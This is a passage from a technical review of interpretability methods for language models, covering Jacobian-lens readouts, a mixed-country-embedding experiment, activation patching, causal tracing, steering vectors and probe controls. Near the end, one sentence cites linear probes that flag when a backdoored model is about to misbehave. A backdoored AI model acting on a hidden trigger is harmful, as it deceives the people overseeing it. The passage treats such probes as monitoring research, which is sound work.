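All of these statistics depend on the same matrix, $J_\ell$, so they are not independent evidence of a change in the model. One fault in the matrix could produce most of the results in the table.

Suppose that at some early layer the J-lens vectors for all words collapsed onto a single line, so that the vector for word $t$ was $c_t u$. The score of that word would be

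$$\langle c_t u,\,h\rangle=c_t\,\langle u,h\rangle.$$

The state $h$ now affects every word's score through the same number, $\langle u,h\rangle$. The lens would return one fixed list of words when this number is positive and the same list in reverse when it is negative. The top word would rarely be the right next token. If the sign varied from position to position without a pattern, the top word would also persist no more than in shuffled text. The statistics would closely resemble those of the early band even if the state contained a lot of content.

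The real collapse is less extreme, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may be causing it. The R-lens results for Qwen3.6-27B support this possibility, since the number of bands in that model depends on the lens.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the lens's failures can carry information about the architecture, because the lens comes from the model's own derivatives and is not fitted to a decoding target. That is plausible, but a derivative can lose information through averaging as well as through the model's design.

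Some of the evidence for a change at this depth comes from the model's weights alone, so the J-lens can't have caused it. Gurnee and colleagues took the vectors that individual feed-forward neurons write and measured how unevenly the attention heads in neighbouring layers respond to them. A high score means that particular heads are set up to handle these vectors. The score rose moderately above its random baseline at the start of the middle band and fell back soon afterwards. The rise doesn't show what kind of processing changes.

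*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes another check that replaced the J-lens vectors with concept vectors built from average differences between activations. Both kinds of vector worked in the same bands of layers. The reviewer considers this significant corroboration, though it is more relevant to where intermediate concepts appear than to what the earlier layers contain.

### Mixing two countries

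The strongest lens-free evidence comes from an experiment with deliberately ambiguous input. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

$$e(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the model receives country B, at $\alpha=1$ it receives country A, and in between a blend that matches no real token. The researchers used sixteen pairs of countries with single-token names in forty sentences. They recorded the state at that position in every layer as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1.

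Their main measure is how far the state has moved from the pure-B state towards the pure-A state at the same layer:

$$s_\ell(\alpha)=\frac{\langle h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0),\;h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rangle}{\|h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\|^2}.$$

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer. In the early layers, it roughly matched the proportion of country A in the blend, so a blend with 30% of A gave a share of about 0.3. From about 38% of the way through the model onward, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched between them when the proportion of A crossed a threshold.

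A linear change of coordinates can't produce this switch. If the state moves evenly along a straight line as $\alpha$ increases, it still does so after any matrix and constant shift are applied, and the share is still $\alpha$. So the layers must have processed the state nonlinearly. Basis mismatch may also occur in these layers, but it can't be all that happens there.

The switch can't be word assembly in the narrow sense either, because each country's name is a single token. The model is processing a word it already has whole, at about the depth where the J-lens becomes readable.

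The response to the mixture sharpened gradually across layers, not suddenly at one layer. The researchers measured sharpness by the width of the transition, which is how much $\alpha$ had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. A perfectly proportional response has a width of 0.8. The width fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth, so the sharpening began well before the middle band and was nearly complete when the band started.

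Many small steps can build up such a switch. Suppose that each layer changes the share from $s$ to

$$3s^2-2s^3,$$

which pushes values below one half down and values above it up. A share of 0.45 becomes 0.43 after one layer, then 0.39, 0.34, 0.26, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.02. By symmetry, a share of 0.55 reaches 0.98. Seven identical layers turn two nearly equal mixtures into opposite answers, although none of them does anything special.

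Gurnee and colleagues also examined the most ambiguous mixture for each pair. An average share of 0.5 could mean that the model stays undecided in every sentence, or that it settles on A in half of them and B in the other half. In early layers, the shares in individual sentences were close to 0.5. By about halfway through the model, the shares for the part of the state along the J-lens vectors were mostly near 0 or 1, while much of the rest of the state was still undecided. By the middle of the band, the shares for both parts had split toward 0 and 1. So on the hardest inputs, the model settles on a country later than one would expect from the onset at 38%.

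The researchers compare this to ignition. According to global workspace theory, ignition is the sudden, all-or-none amplification by which one interpretation of an ambiguous input wins out in the brain. The researchers say it is unclear whether entry into the model's workspace is equally sharp and competitive.

### Commitment and content

The experiment shows when the mixture resolves to one country, not when information about the country first appears. The smooth early response shows that the early state still contains both parts of the mixture in roughly their original proportions. It isn't evidence that the early layers lack information about the country, because that information is already in the input embedding, where a probe could easily tell France from Japan.

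At the same position, the J-lens showed the country's name after only a few layers when the input was a single country. When the input was an ambiguous mixture of two countries, neither name appeared that early. By 38% of the depth, one of the names appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures. An early layer can therefore be readable for ordinary input long before the sharpening is complete.

This limits how much the switch can explain about early noise. Real text contains whole tokens instead of blends, so the model doesn't have to choose between two embeddings. It does have to settle the meaning of ambiguous words such as "bank", and the same process might do both. But a blend is unlike anything in the training data, and the sharpening might clean up a strange input. The feed-forward blocks might also be retrieving facts about the country, which would give a sharp response if they retrieve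 facts about France only when the state looks mostly like France.

Testing ambiguous words could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could use sentences whose context favours the river or the financial sense of "bank" to different degrees, and measure whether the state at a later word settles on one sense over the same layers. If it does, the sharpening is part of how the model ordinarily processes text.

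### Stages between assembly and the middle layers

The feature engineering stage that Lad and colleagues place after detokenization could occupy the layers between word assembly and the middle layers. Lombardo and colleagues' first stretch of layers also ends about 20% of the way through the model, close to where assembly ends and the sharpening begins.

Busigin and Pinter provide evidence that models assemble a word before they add information from its context. They took the direction that separates successful from failed splits in isolated words and applied it to words in Wikipedia sentences. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, it worked almost as well on the words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.94 for isolated words. Across all twelve models, the difference at the corresponding layer was at most 0.04. In deeper layers, the direction from isolated words did much worse than one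 fitted to words in sentences.

Both directions come from the same layer, so a change of coordinates between layers can't explain the difference. Busigin and Pinter argue that the state at first represents little more than the assembled word, and that context from the rest of the sentence then changes how it represents the outcome. Context integration is therefore a good candidate for what happens after word assembly, although the test concerns only one property of the word.

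*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports another change without using a lens. It classifies tokens as attracting or repelling according to how their representations relate to those of other tokens in the text. In early layers, nearly all the classified tokens are of one type, and function words such as "the" tend to repel. In the middle layers many tokens switch type, and some switch back, before the pattern settles in the late layers. This happened in every model tested. The switch concerns grammar more than the content of words, and its location in the middle layers is too imprecise to tie it to the boundary in Claude.

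Claude's three bands don't map neatly onto Qwen3.6-27B, where the J-lens has four or five, but one middle-layer result appears in both models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens vectors no more than random directions in the early band, but about ten times as much in the middle band. *R-lens* reports that the Qwen model amplifies both J-lens and R-lens vectors, and that in the later middle layers it amplifies them clearly more than the vectors that single neurons write. Because the two lenses agree, the effect is less likely to depend on how the J-lens handles derivatives.

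*The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes a general measure of ignition-like transitions, partly to compare transformers with state-space models such as Mamba, which don't use attention to route information between all positions. The transition should be weaker in Mamba if it depends on that routing, but both kinds of model could show it if feed-forward processing at a single position is enough.

Nobody seems to have repeated the mixed-embedding experiment on an open model, although it needs no lens and no training. Llama2-7B would be a good choice, because Busigin and Pinter have already measured how long it takes to assemble words. Sharpening between 21% and 42% of the depth would fall at about layers 7 to 13, just after the model has joined even six-fragment words. If the switch sharpened there, it would be direct evidence of a separate process that follows assembly. If it was already sharp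 by layer 6, sharpening and assembly could be parts of the same process.

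## Do interventions and readouts agree about which layers matter?

If early layers represent content in different coordinates from later layers, activation patching should work there even though lenses return noise, because the model's own later layers process the copied activations. Patching early layers often does work, but in many experiments it would work no matter what those layers had computed.

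### What a patching curve measures

Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and assume that each country is a single token. A researcher copies a state from the first run, called the clean run, into the second, called the corrupted run. The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalize it as

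$$e=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the difference is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the effect is (1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Lincroft and colleagues note that researchers usually repeat this across many layers, positions and prompt pairs and plot the effect against depth.

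Some points on these curves are known in advance. Replacing the whole state at the country's position before the first layer swaps the embedding of "Italy" for that of "France". The model then processes the clean prompt, so the effect is exactly 1. Replacing the state at "is" after the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes its prediction from that state alone.

| Position | Effect before the first layer | Effect after the last layer |
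|---|---|---|
| "The", "capital", "of" | 0 | 0 |
| The country | 1 | 0 |
| "is" | 0 | 1 |

The architecture fixes these values, so they would be the same in an untrained model, as long as its scores differed between the two prompts. Between the endpoints, the country's curve falls and the curve for "is" rises as attention moves information from the country to "is". For the athletes in Pythia 2.8B, we would expect this shift around layer 16, which contains the most important attention head for moving the sport.

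So the curves show where the difference between the two prompts is at each depth, but not where the model retrieves the capital. The model could retrieve "Paris" at the country's position and then move it to "is", or it could move the country to "is" and retrieve "Paris" there. Both would give nearly the same curves.

A patch in a late layer also includes the effects of earlier layers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Patching in the neuron's output from the clean run restores "Prize", even though the head is still processing random words, because that output already reflects what the head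 did in the clean run. Patching in only the head's clean output does not restore "Prize", because the neuron responds only when "Peace" is also present.

Patching either the head or the neuron in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, breaks the prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish denoising, which tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behaviour, from noising, which tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A researcher who only denoised this model would conclude that only the second layer matters.

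### Single components and self-repair

Patching a single component, as Busigin and Pinter did to locate word assembly, comes closer to showing where a model computes something. A component's output contains only what that component adds, so it doesn't automatically carry everything from earlier layers.

Disabling a single component can understate its effect, because other parts of the model may compensate. If a researcher disables an attention head that normally copies a name into the answer, a previously inactive backup head may copy the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 finding that this self-repair makes up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that adds 1 to the answer's score would lower the score by only about 0.3.

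Self-repair also affects the two directions of patching differently. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, corrupting one in the clean run (noising) changes little, while restoring one in the corrupted run recovers the answer. Self-repair could also distort comparisons between layers. Only later components can compensate for a corrupted head, so an early head has many layers after it that might do so, and a head in the last layer has none. Noising might therefore understate the importance of early layers.

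### Causal tracing and model editing

The best-known layer profile from patching comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022), which introduced causal tracing. The researchers added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored the clean outputs of several neighbouring feed-forward blocks at once. This raised the probability of the correct answer mainly in early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token. They concluded that the model recalls facts there, and changed individual facts by editing the weights of a feed-forward block in that range.

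If the conclusion was right, tracing should have predicted which layers were best to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that tracing gave essentially no guidance. Edits could succeed in layers that tracing had not identified. An edit only has to add a new answer to the residual stream strongly enough to override the old one, and this may be possible at many depths, regardless of where the model normally retrieves the fact.

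The profile also depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they added random noise to the subject, restoring five feed-forward blocks at a time gave a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower"), the peak was hardly visible. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

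The researchers suspect that adding noise pushes the model into states it never encounters in ordinary text. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In clean runs, the attention heads that copy the right name gave "Mary" 58% of their attention. When the researchers swapped a name, the pattern stayed the same with the roles exchanged. When they added noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other, so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. But noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping tokens gave a more concentrated profile than adding noise did.

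The peak also depends on restoring several layers together. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 blocks, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same blocks one at a time. Restoring single blocks gave only a weak peak at layer 15. The first three layers had large effects, but Zhang and Nanda disregard these because GPT-2's first feed-forward block strongly affects the output on any task.

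### Why the measure matters

Some studies report the change in the right answer's probability instead of the logit difference. This can make one layer look decisive when several layers contribute equally. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference by 2 increases the probability from 0.2% to 1.8% if the difference starts at −6, but from 27% to 73% if it starts at −1. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the logit difference rises modestly around layer 17 of GPT-2 medium, but the probability jumps. The answer's rank jumps around layer 15 and barely changes at other layers.

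Measuring probability instead of the logit difference can also change how much each token position appears to matter. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. The evidence that facts are recalled at the last subject token is therefore much stronger when measured by probability.

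Both papers prefer the logit difference, but a patch that simply damages the model will look like partial recovery on this metric. This happens because the corrupted model strongly favours the wrong answer, and the damage lowers that answer's score. Checking the two answers' scores separately reveals the problem.

### Errors in gradient estimates

Patching thousands of components one by one is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. If $M$ is the output measure, $a$ is a component's activation and $\delta$ is the change that the patch would make to it, the estimate is

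$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta .$$

This assumes that the output responds linearly. Suppose a later feed-forward unit adds $\max(0,\,x-1)$ to the answer's score, and that $x$ is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Actually patching the component raises the score by 2, but the slope at $x=0$ is zero, so the component's estimated effect is also zero.

Like attribution patching, the Jacobian lens relies on derivatives of the later layers, so the errors of attribution patching give some idea of how misleading such derivatives can be. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with the results of real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of those effects. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching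 but 27th by the estimate.

Most of the error came from the later layers' response to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for this curvature reduced the error on one GPT-2 task from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when the researchers divided the change into five smaller steps. On a task with Pythia-410M, where the changes were too large for the approximation, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Using five steps reduced it to 18%.

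On that Pythia task, Zhang and Wang's warning score for unreliable estimates was highest in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which contain the heads that perform the task. This suggests that derivatives don't simply get worse with distance from the output, which would make the errors largest in the first layers.

A comparison of two robot-control models also leaves it unclear at which layers estimates of patching effects are least accurate. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the written instructions and compared estimated with real patching effects at selected layers. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. When they reversed directions such as "left" and "right", the estimates for several π0.5 layers were close to zero, although real patching had strong negative effects. One passage of the paper places π0.5's largest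 errors in the early layers, but according to another, the estimates track real patching reasonably well there and get worse later.

### A case where patching and the lens agree

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied why models often use a word after being told not to. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, answered questions in one word, with and without an instruction such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'". At the position where the answer begins, the logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability through layer 21. The word's probability then rose in layers 22 to 27, with or without the instruction. When the model followed the instruction, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell.

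Rana then patched states from the run without the instruction into the run with it, at the same position. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. When the model had obeyed the instruction, the patch raised the probability by at most 0.07 through layer 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. Both methods suggest that the instruction takes effect at this position mainly in the last few layers.

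The evidence for this is the small effect up to layer 25 and the jump at layer 26. The value at layer 27 only measures how much the instruction had lowered the word's probability overall, because replacing the final state at the last position reproduces the other run's prediction by construction.

The agreement also concerns only the instruction. Both prompts contain the same question, so patching between them can't show whether an earlier state at the answer position already represents "Paris". Patching between questions with different answers would test that.

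An earlier version of Rana's study had errors in both methods. The lens applied the final normalization twice at the last layer, and the patching code reused stored states that earlier patches had altered. The corrected version checks that the lens reproduces the model's real prediction at the last layer and that a run with no replacements gives exactly the original result.

### Early recovery and late failure

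*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, August 2026) reports that patching points to early layers and another measurement points to late ones. The researchers added typos and similar noise to problems that language models could otherwise solve. They then copied hidden states from the clean runs into the noisy runs, one layer at a time, and counted how many failed problems the model then solved. In Llama-3-8B, recovery peaked at layer 1 and stayed above the baseline through layer 8. In Phi-3.5-mini, it peaked in layers 1 to 8.

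Another test measured, at each layer, whether the noise moved the model's average state farther on problems the model failed than on those it still solved. In Phi-3.5-mini, the two groups were nearly indistinguishable through layer 14 for most kinds of noise. The difference was largest in layers 28 to 32, where it was usually 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. The other four models showed a similar difference in their late layers.

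In the two models with the most reliable patching results, the distance and the patching effect correlated at −0.72 to −0.88 across layers. But neighbouring layers are so similar that these correlations are based on the equivalent of only about three to five independent observations.

The two results needn't conflict. Noise enters with the input, so restoring a clean state early removes it before later layers can amplify it. A failure may become visible only after those layers have amplified the noise.

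The early peak could also be due to the length of the answers. Many problems require the model to write out its reasoning, and each new token attends to information stored from the prompt at every layer. Replacing the prompt's states at layer 1 makes nearly all of that information clean, while replacing them at layer 28 leaves the information from lower layers noisy. Early patches would then repair more of the model even if no early layer were especially important. This is an inference, and it assumes that the patch covers the whole prompt. Results for Qwen2.5-14B fit this explanation, since patching recovered 73% of failures in the first third of the layers, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last.

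Labiosa and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they replaced the states at all layers, which should restore nearly every clean answer. This restored 100% in Phi-3.5-mini and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but at most 67% in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, so they treated those three as exploratory. In the second, they patched in random vectors, which should restore almost nothing. This restored 20.5% in Qwen2.5-14B, so some of the recovery there may not depend on the clean content.

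Finally, they trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, to repair the damage at different depths. On long mathematical answers, adapters did the most harm in the early layers that patching had identified. This effect was much weaker on multiple-choice questions. An early adapter changes the input to every later layer, even on clean text that the model already handles well. As with editing facts, a layer where a patch works can be a poor place to change the weights.

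### Steering without a readable answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) reports vectors that make a model give the right answer even though the logit lens doesn't find that answer at any layer. To make such a vector, Nadaf took the model's average state after prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and subtracted the average after prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the state at the end of a new prompt can make the model perform the task.

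Nadaf tested 12 tasks on 6 models and counted a method as successful if it reached 10% accuracy.

| Result | Combinations of task and model |
|---|---|
| Steering and the lens both succeed | 58 |
| Only steering succeeds | 10 |
| Only the lens succeeds | 3 |
| Neither succeeds | 1 |

The gaps can be large. On capitals, adding the vector at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B gave 88% accuracy, but the lens placed the right token in its top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts. When the chat version of the same model had to find a word's first letter, the figures were 96% and 4.7%.

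Nadaf argues that the vectors encode an instruction rather than an answer. This would resolve the conflict over layers, since an instruction to name a capital can be present at layer 4, long before the capital is. When Nadaf decoded the vectors through the unembedding, even very effective ones produced unrelated fragments such as "deo" and "aber".

The lens result for capitals is doubtful, however. The 5.6% comes from layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens should return the model's own prediction. If the figure is right, the unsteered model almost never ranks the capital among its ten most likely next tokens. That would be surprising for a prompt like "The capital of France is", so the scoring may be faulty, perhaps because of a mismatch between tokens with and without a leading space. Rana's check at the last layer would help to find the fault.

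The scoring rules also differ. Steering succeeds if the right answer appears anywhere in the model's output, which is usually up to five tokens long, while the lens is scored on how it ranks the answer's first token at a single position. If the answer is "Paris" and the model writes "the city of Paris", steering succeeds, but the lens could still fail.

Nadaf tried to rule out basis mismatch with a simplified tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 gaps (this check counts more gaps than the main comparison). But this lens only rescales each coordinate and adds a constant. Because it can't rotate directions, it couldn't have recovered the cat and the dog in the toy model with turned directions, and the check leaves the main form of basis mismatch untested.

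A small nonlinear probe did better, closing 5 of the 10 gaps. On capitals, it worked best at layer 2, where the right token was in its top ten 40% of the time. Top-ten scores can easily be misleading, however. On the colours of objects, the probe reached 82–88%, but a control probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because a top-ten list can contain most common colours whatever the object is. The five remaining gaps are weak evidence that the information is missing, since each task had only about 50 to 75 different training inputs.

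Nadaf also used patching to locate the vectors' effects. The effect of patching peaked in layers 12 to 18 of the Llama base model, whereas Nadaf gives layers 2 to 8 as the best place to add the vectors. These ranges don't overlap, although Nadaf describes them as overlapping substantially.

### Near-zero effects at every layer

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026), patching finds nothing in LLaMA-2 13B, although a linear probe and the logit lens both do. Marín appended either a right or a wrong answer to 300 questions. About a third of the way through the model, the probe distinguished the two cases with 85% accuracy. At 85% of the depth, after a wrong answer, the logit lens gave the wrong token about 11.5 times the probability of the right one. Marín notes that this could mean the model is rejecting the answer or just favoring the word it has just read.

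Marín then replaced the input to each layer in the wrong-answer run with the corresponding state from the right-answer run. A value of 1 means the replacement fully restored the right token's score.

- In LLaMA-2 13B, the average effect was about 0 at every depth.
- In Mistral 7B, it was around 0.2, with a standard deviation of nearly 1.
- In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1 or higher at every depth, including the first layer.

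Marín excludes the StableLM-2 result as a software fault, arguing that a patch at the first layer can't restore the answer and that recovery can't exceed 1. The first reason is wrong for the design the paper describes. If the two runs differ only in their last token, every earlier position has the same states in both, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Replacing the whole state at the last position therefore makes the wrong-answer run identical to the right-answer run from that layer onwards, so recovery must be exactly 1 at every layer, including the first.

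The StableLM-2 curve is therefore the closest to what a working patch would produce, and the near-zero LLaMA-2 curve is more suspicious. StableLM-2's values are also wrong, because they should all be exactly 1, but their standard deviations are 0.7 to 0.9 and the average on one type of question is 1.38.

The experiment may not have used single-token answers, as Marín specifies, because the examples in the paper are full sentences, such as "Drive. You need the car at the car wash." With sentences, an early patch at the last position could fail because the other positions would still contain the wrong answer. A patch just before the last layer should still restore nearly everything, since only one layer of computation remains, but the average effect in LLaMA-2's late layers was −0.05. So with either kind of answer, the experiment doesn't show whether the model's response to wrong answers depends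 on particular layers.

### What the comparisons mean for the three explanations

If a patch succeeds at a layer where the lens returns noise, then later layers can use something in that layer's state. This result is equally consistent with basis mismatch and with a failure of the reading method. If the patched token differs between the prompts, the result is also consistent with an early layer having computed nothing, because the embedding alone carries the difference.

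A better test uses a position where both prompts have the same token, as with the athletes who share the surname Johnson. The patching effect at "Johnson" starts at 0, so any rise must come from the first name. If the patch and a linear probe both succeed at layer 4 while the logit lens fails, layer 4 contains the information in directions that the unembedding doesn't decode. If the J-lens also fails, the cause is probably its approximation of the later layers, since the J-lens is supposed to correct the coordinates.

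Busigin and Pinter's experiments on words that differ only in their first fragment already have this design. By layer 2, Llama2-7B has largely assembled a word that was split into two fragments. If a lens still returns noise at the word's position ten layers later, word assembly can't be the reason.

When neither patching nor a lens detects a piece of information at a position, the simplest explanation is that the information hasn't reached that position yet. For example, neither detects an athlete's sport at the end of the prompt in the early layers of Pythia 2.8B.

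The errors in attribution patching only partly support the third explanation. They show that derivatives can give badly wrong estimates of how later layers respond, but in Pythia-410M the least reliable estimates were in the middle of the model. The J-lens gives its clearest readings in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so such errors don't necessarily make a lens unreadable. A direct test would compare estimated and real patching effects for whole states at every layer of Qwen3.6-27B. If the gap were largest in the first third of the layers, and the R-lens's altered backward pass reduced it there, errors in the derivatives would be a likely cause of the J-lens's noise in those layers.

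## What a probe at one layer can support

Unlike lenses and patches, a probe doesn't depend on a model's later layers or on an approximation of them. But its accuracy varies with the labels, the number of examples and the type of classifier, so a curve of accuracy against depth is easy to misinterpret.

### Why accuracy can rise without new information

When a probe's accuracy rises with depth, it is tempting to conclude that the model is adding information about the property. In the strict sense of information theory, this is impossible. Let $Y$ be the property and $H_\ell$ the states at layer $\ell$ for all positions up to the one under study. The model computes $H_{\ell+1}$ from $H_\ell$ alone, so the data-processing inequality applies:

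$$I(Y;H_{\ell+1})\le I(Y;H_\ell).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the states reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Processing the states can't add information about $Y$.

A later layer can make the same information easier to extract. The toy layer stores "cat" as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and "dog" as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four states equally common. A straight line can put at most three of the four states on the correct side, so a linear probe reaches 75% accuracy at best. If the next feed-forward block multiplies the two coordinates and writes the product to a third, that coordinate is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. A linear probe then reaches 100%, even though both layers hold exactly one bit about the animal.

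The inequality applies to all positions taken together. A single position can still gain information from other positions through attention, as when information about the sport moves from the "Jordan" position to the "of" position.

It also assumes a decoder with the mapping from text to $Y$ built in. An athlete's name determines his sport, so someone with a complete list of athletes and their sports could look up the answer from the input. A probe learns only from its training examples, so it can succeed on other athletes only if the states of athletes who play the same sport have something in common. A rise in accuracy on new athletes is therefore good evidence that the model has retrieved something it learned in training, even though the earlier layers already determined the answer.

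Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the stronger result that, with probability one, a standard decoder-only transformer gives any two different prompts different final states at the last position. The proof relies on the state varying smoothly with the model's weights. The weight settings at which two given prompts produce the same state are so rare that random initialization almost surely avoids them, and training doesn't lead into them. Since the states at any layer determine the final one, each layer's full set of states must also differ between prompts. For a property fixed by the input, the inequality therefore becomes an equality at every layer.

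The researchers also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at layer 1 and 0.620 apart at the last layer. They then recovered prompts by testing, at each position, which candidate token reproduces the observed state. On GPT-2 small, this recovered 20-token prompts exactly in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

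Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why probes fail. They are right about the input text as a whole, but their theorem also holds for a randomly initialized model. Showing that a state contains a property of the input is therefore little evidence of what the model has learned.

Recovery can also take a lot of computation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. A longer search over up to 10,000 candidates per position raised this to 97.5%, at about 27 seconds per token. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore counts a model as invertible only if someone can find and run the inverse in practice. Probing needs a similar standard, based on how simple a decoder can be and how many examples it needs. Barez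 and colleagues describe a formal version called minimum description length, which favours probes that are accurate and simple.

### Four claims about a layer

A statement such as "layer 12 represents the sport" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The state determines the property | Recovery by any decoder, or a proof |
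| Linearly readable | A weighted sum of the state's coordinates predicts the property | A linear probe that beats its controls on new examples |
| Used | The representation affects what the model does | An intervention on that representation |
| Available for report | The model can state the property when asked | Correct answers to direct questions, and an intervention at that layer that changes them |

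A failed probe can't establish that a property is absent. The architecture sometimes can: the state at "po" can't depend on a later "or".

Barez and colleagues describe two ways to test whether a model uses what a probe has found. Amnesic probing removes the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

In the first test, the researcher removes the part of the model's state $h$ that lies along the probe's direction $w$. If $h=(3,4)$ and $w=(0,2)$, the result is $(3,0)$. If the model then does worse at a task that requires the property, it was probably relying on what the researcher removed. In the second test, the researcher patches only the part of the state along the probe's direction from one prompt into another. Patching the whole state would show that something in it matters, but not that the probe had found it.

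Even if removing the direction changes nothing, the model may still use the property, because it may have another copy. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether vision–language models would answer correctly. In LLaVA-1.5, removing the five neurons that mattered most to the probe lowered accuracy at identifying objects by 8.3 points. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, destroying about half of the state's dimensions at the signal's peak layer lowered accuracy by at most one point. The researchers attribute this smaller drop to these two models spreading the signal widely.

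Some applications don't require evidence that the model uses the information a probe detects. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that detect when a model with a hidden backdoor is about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Such a monitor only has to detect this reliably on new examples. Explaining how the backdoor works would require interventions.

### Control tasks, word-only floors and untrained models

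A control task tests whether a probe is memorizing. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps it the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the property}-\text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

Suppose a probe at layer 2 scores 92% on the property and 85% on random labels, while a probe at layer 20 scores 88% and 60%. The layer 2 probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 7 points, compared with 28 at layer 20. Probes can memorize labels especially easily at early layers because the states there still largely identify the current token.

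In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to count how often a letter occurs in a word. They argue that control tasks don't apply because no word appeared in both the training and the test data. Separating the words this way rules out memorizing whole words, but a probe can still use shortcuts that work on new words.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found several such shortcuts in their data. For example, only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times, so predicting the count from word length alone was right 44% of the time, while always guessing the most common count was right 31% of the time. They therefore compared each probe with a floor, the best score of any predictor that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it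 contains.

The counting probes beat this floor in only 2 of 16 models. Balancing the word lengths wasn't enough, because the letter in the question and the number of repeated letters also predicted the answer. After the researchers removed these clues too, the probes beat the floor in 14 models.

Datta and colleagues balanced their words by count, which does not remove the link with length. Length could explain part of their accuracies of over 80%, but it is unlikely to explain them fully. In both studies, a new word can also end in a familiar token, so a probe for a word's last letter could memorize that the token "ing" ends in "g". A control that assigns random labels to final tokens would measure this memorization, but neither study ran one.

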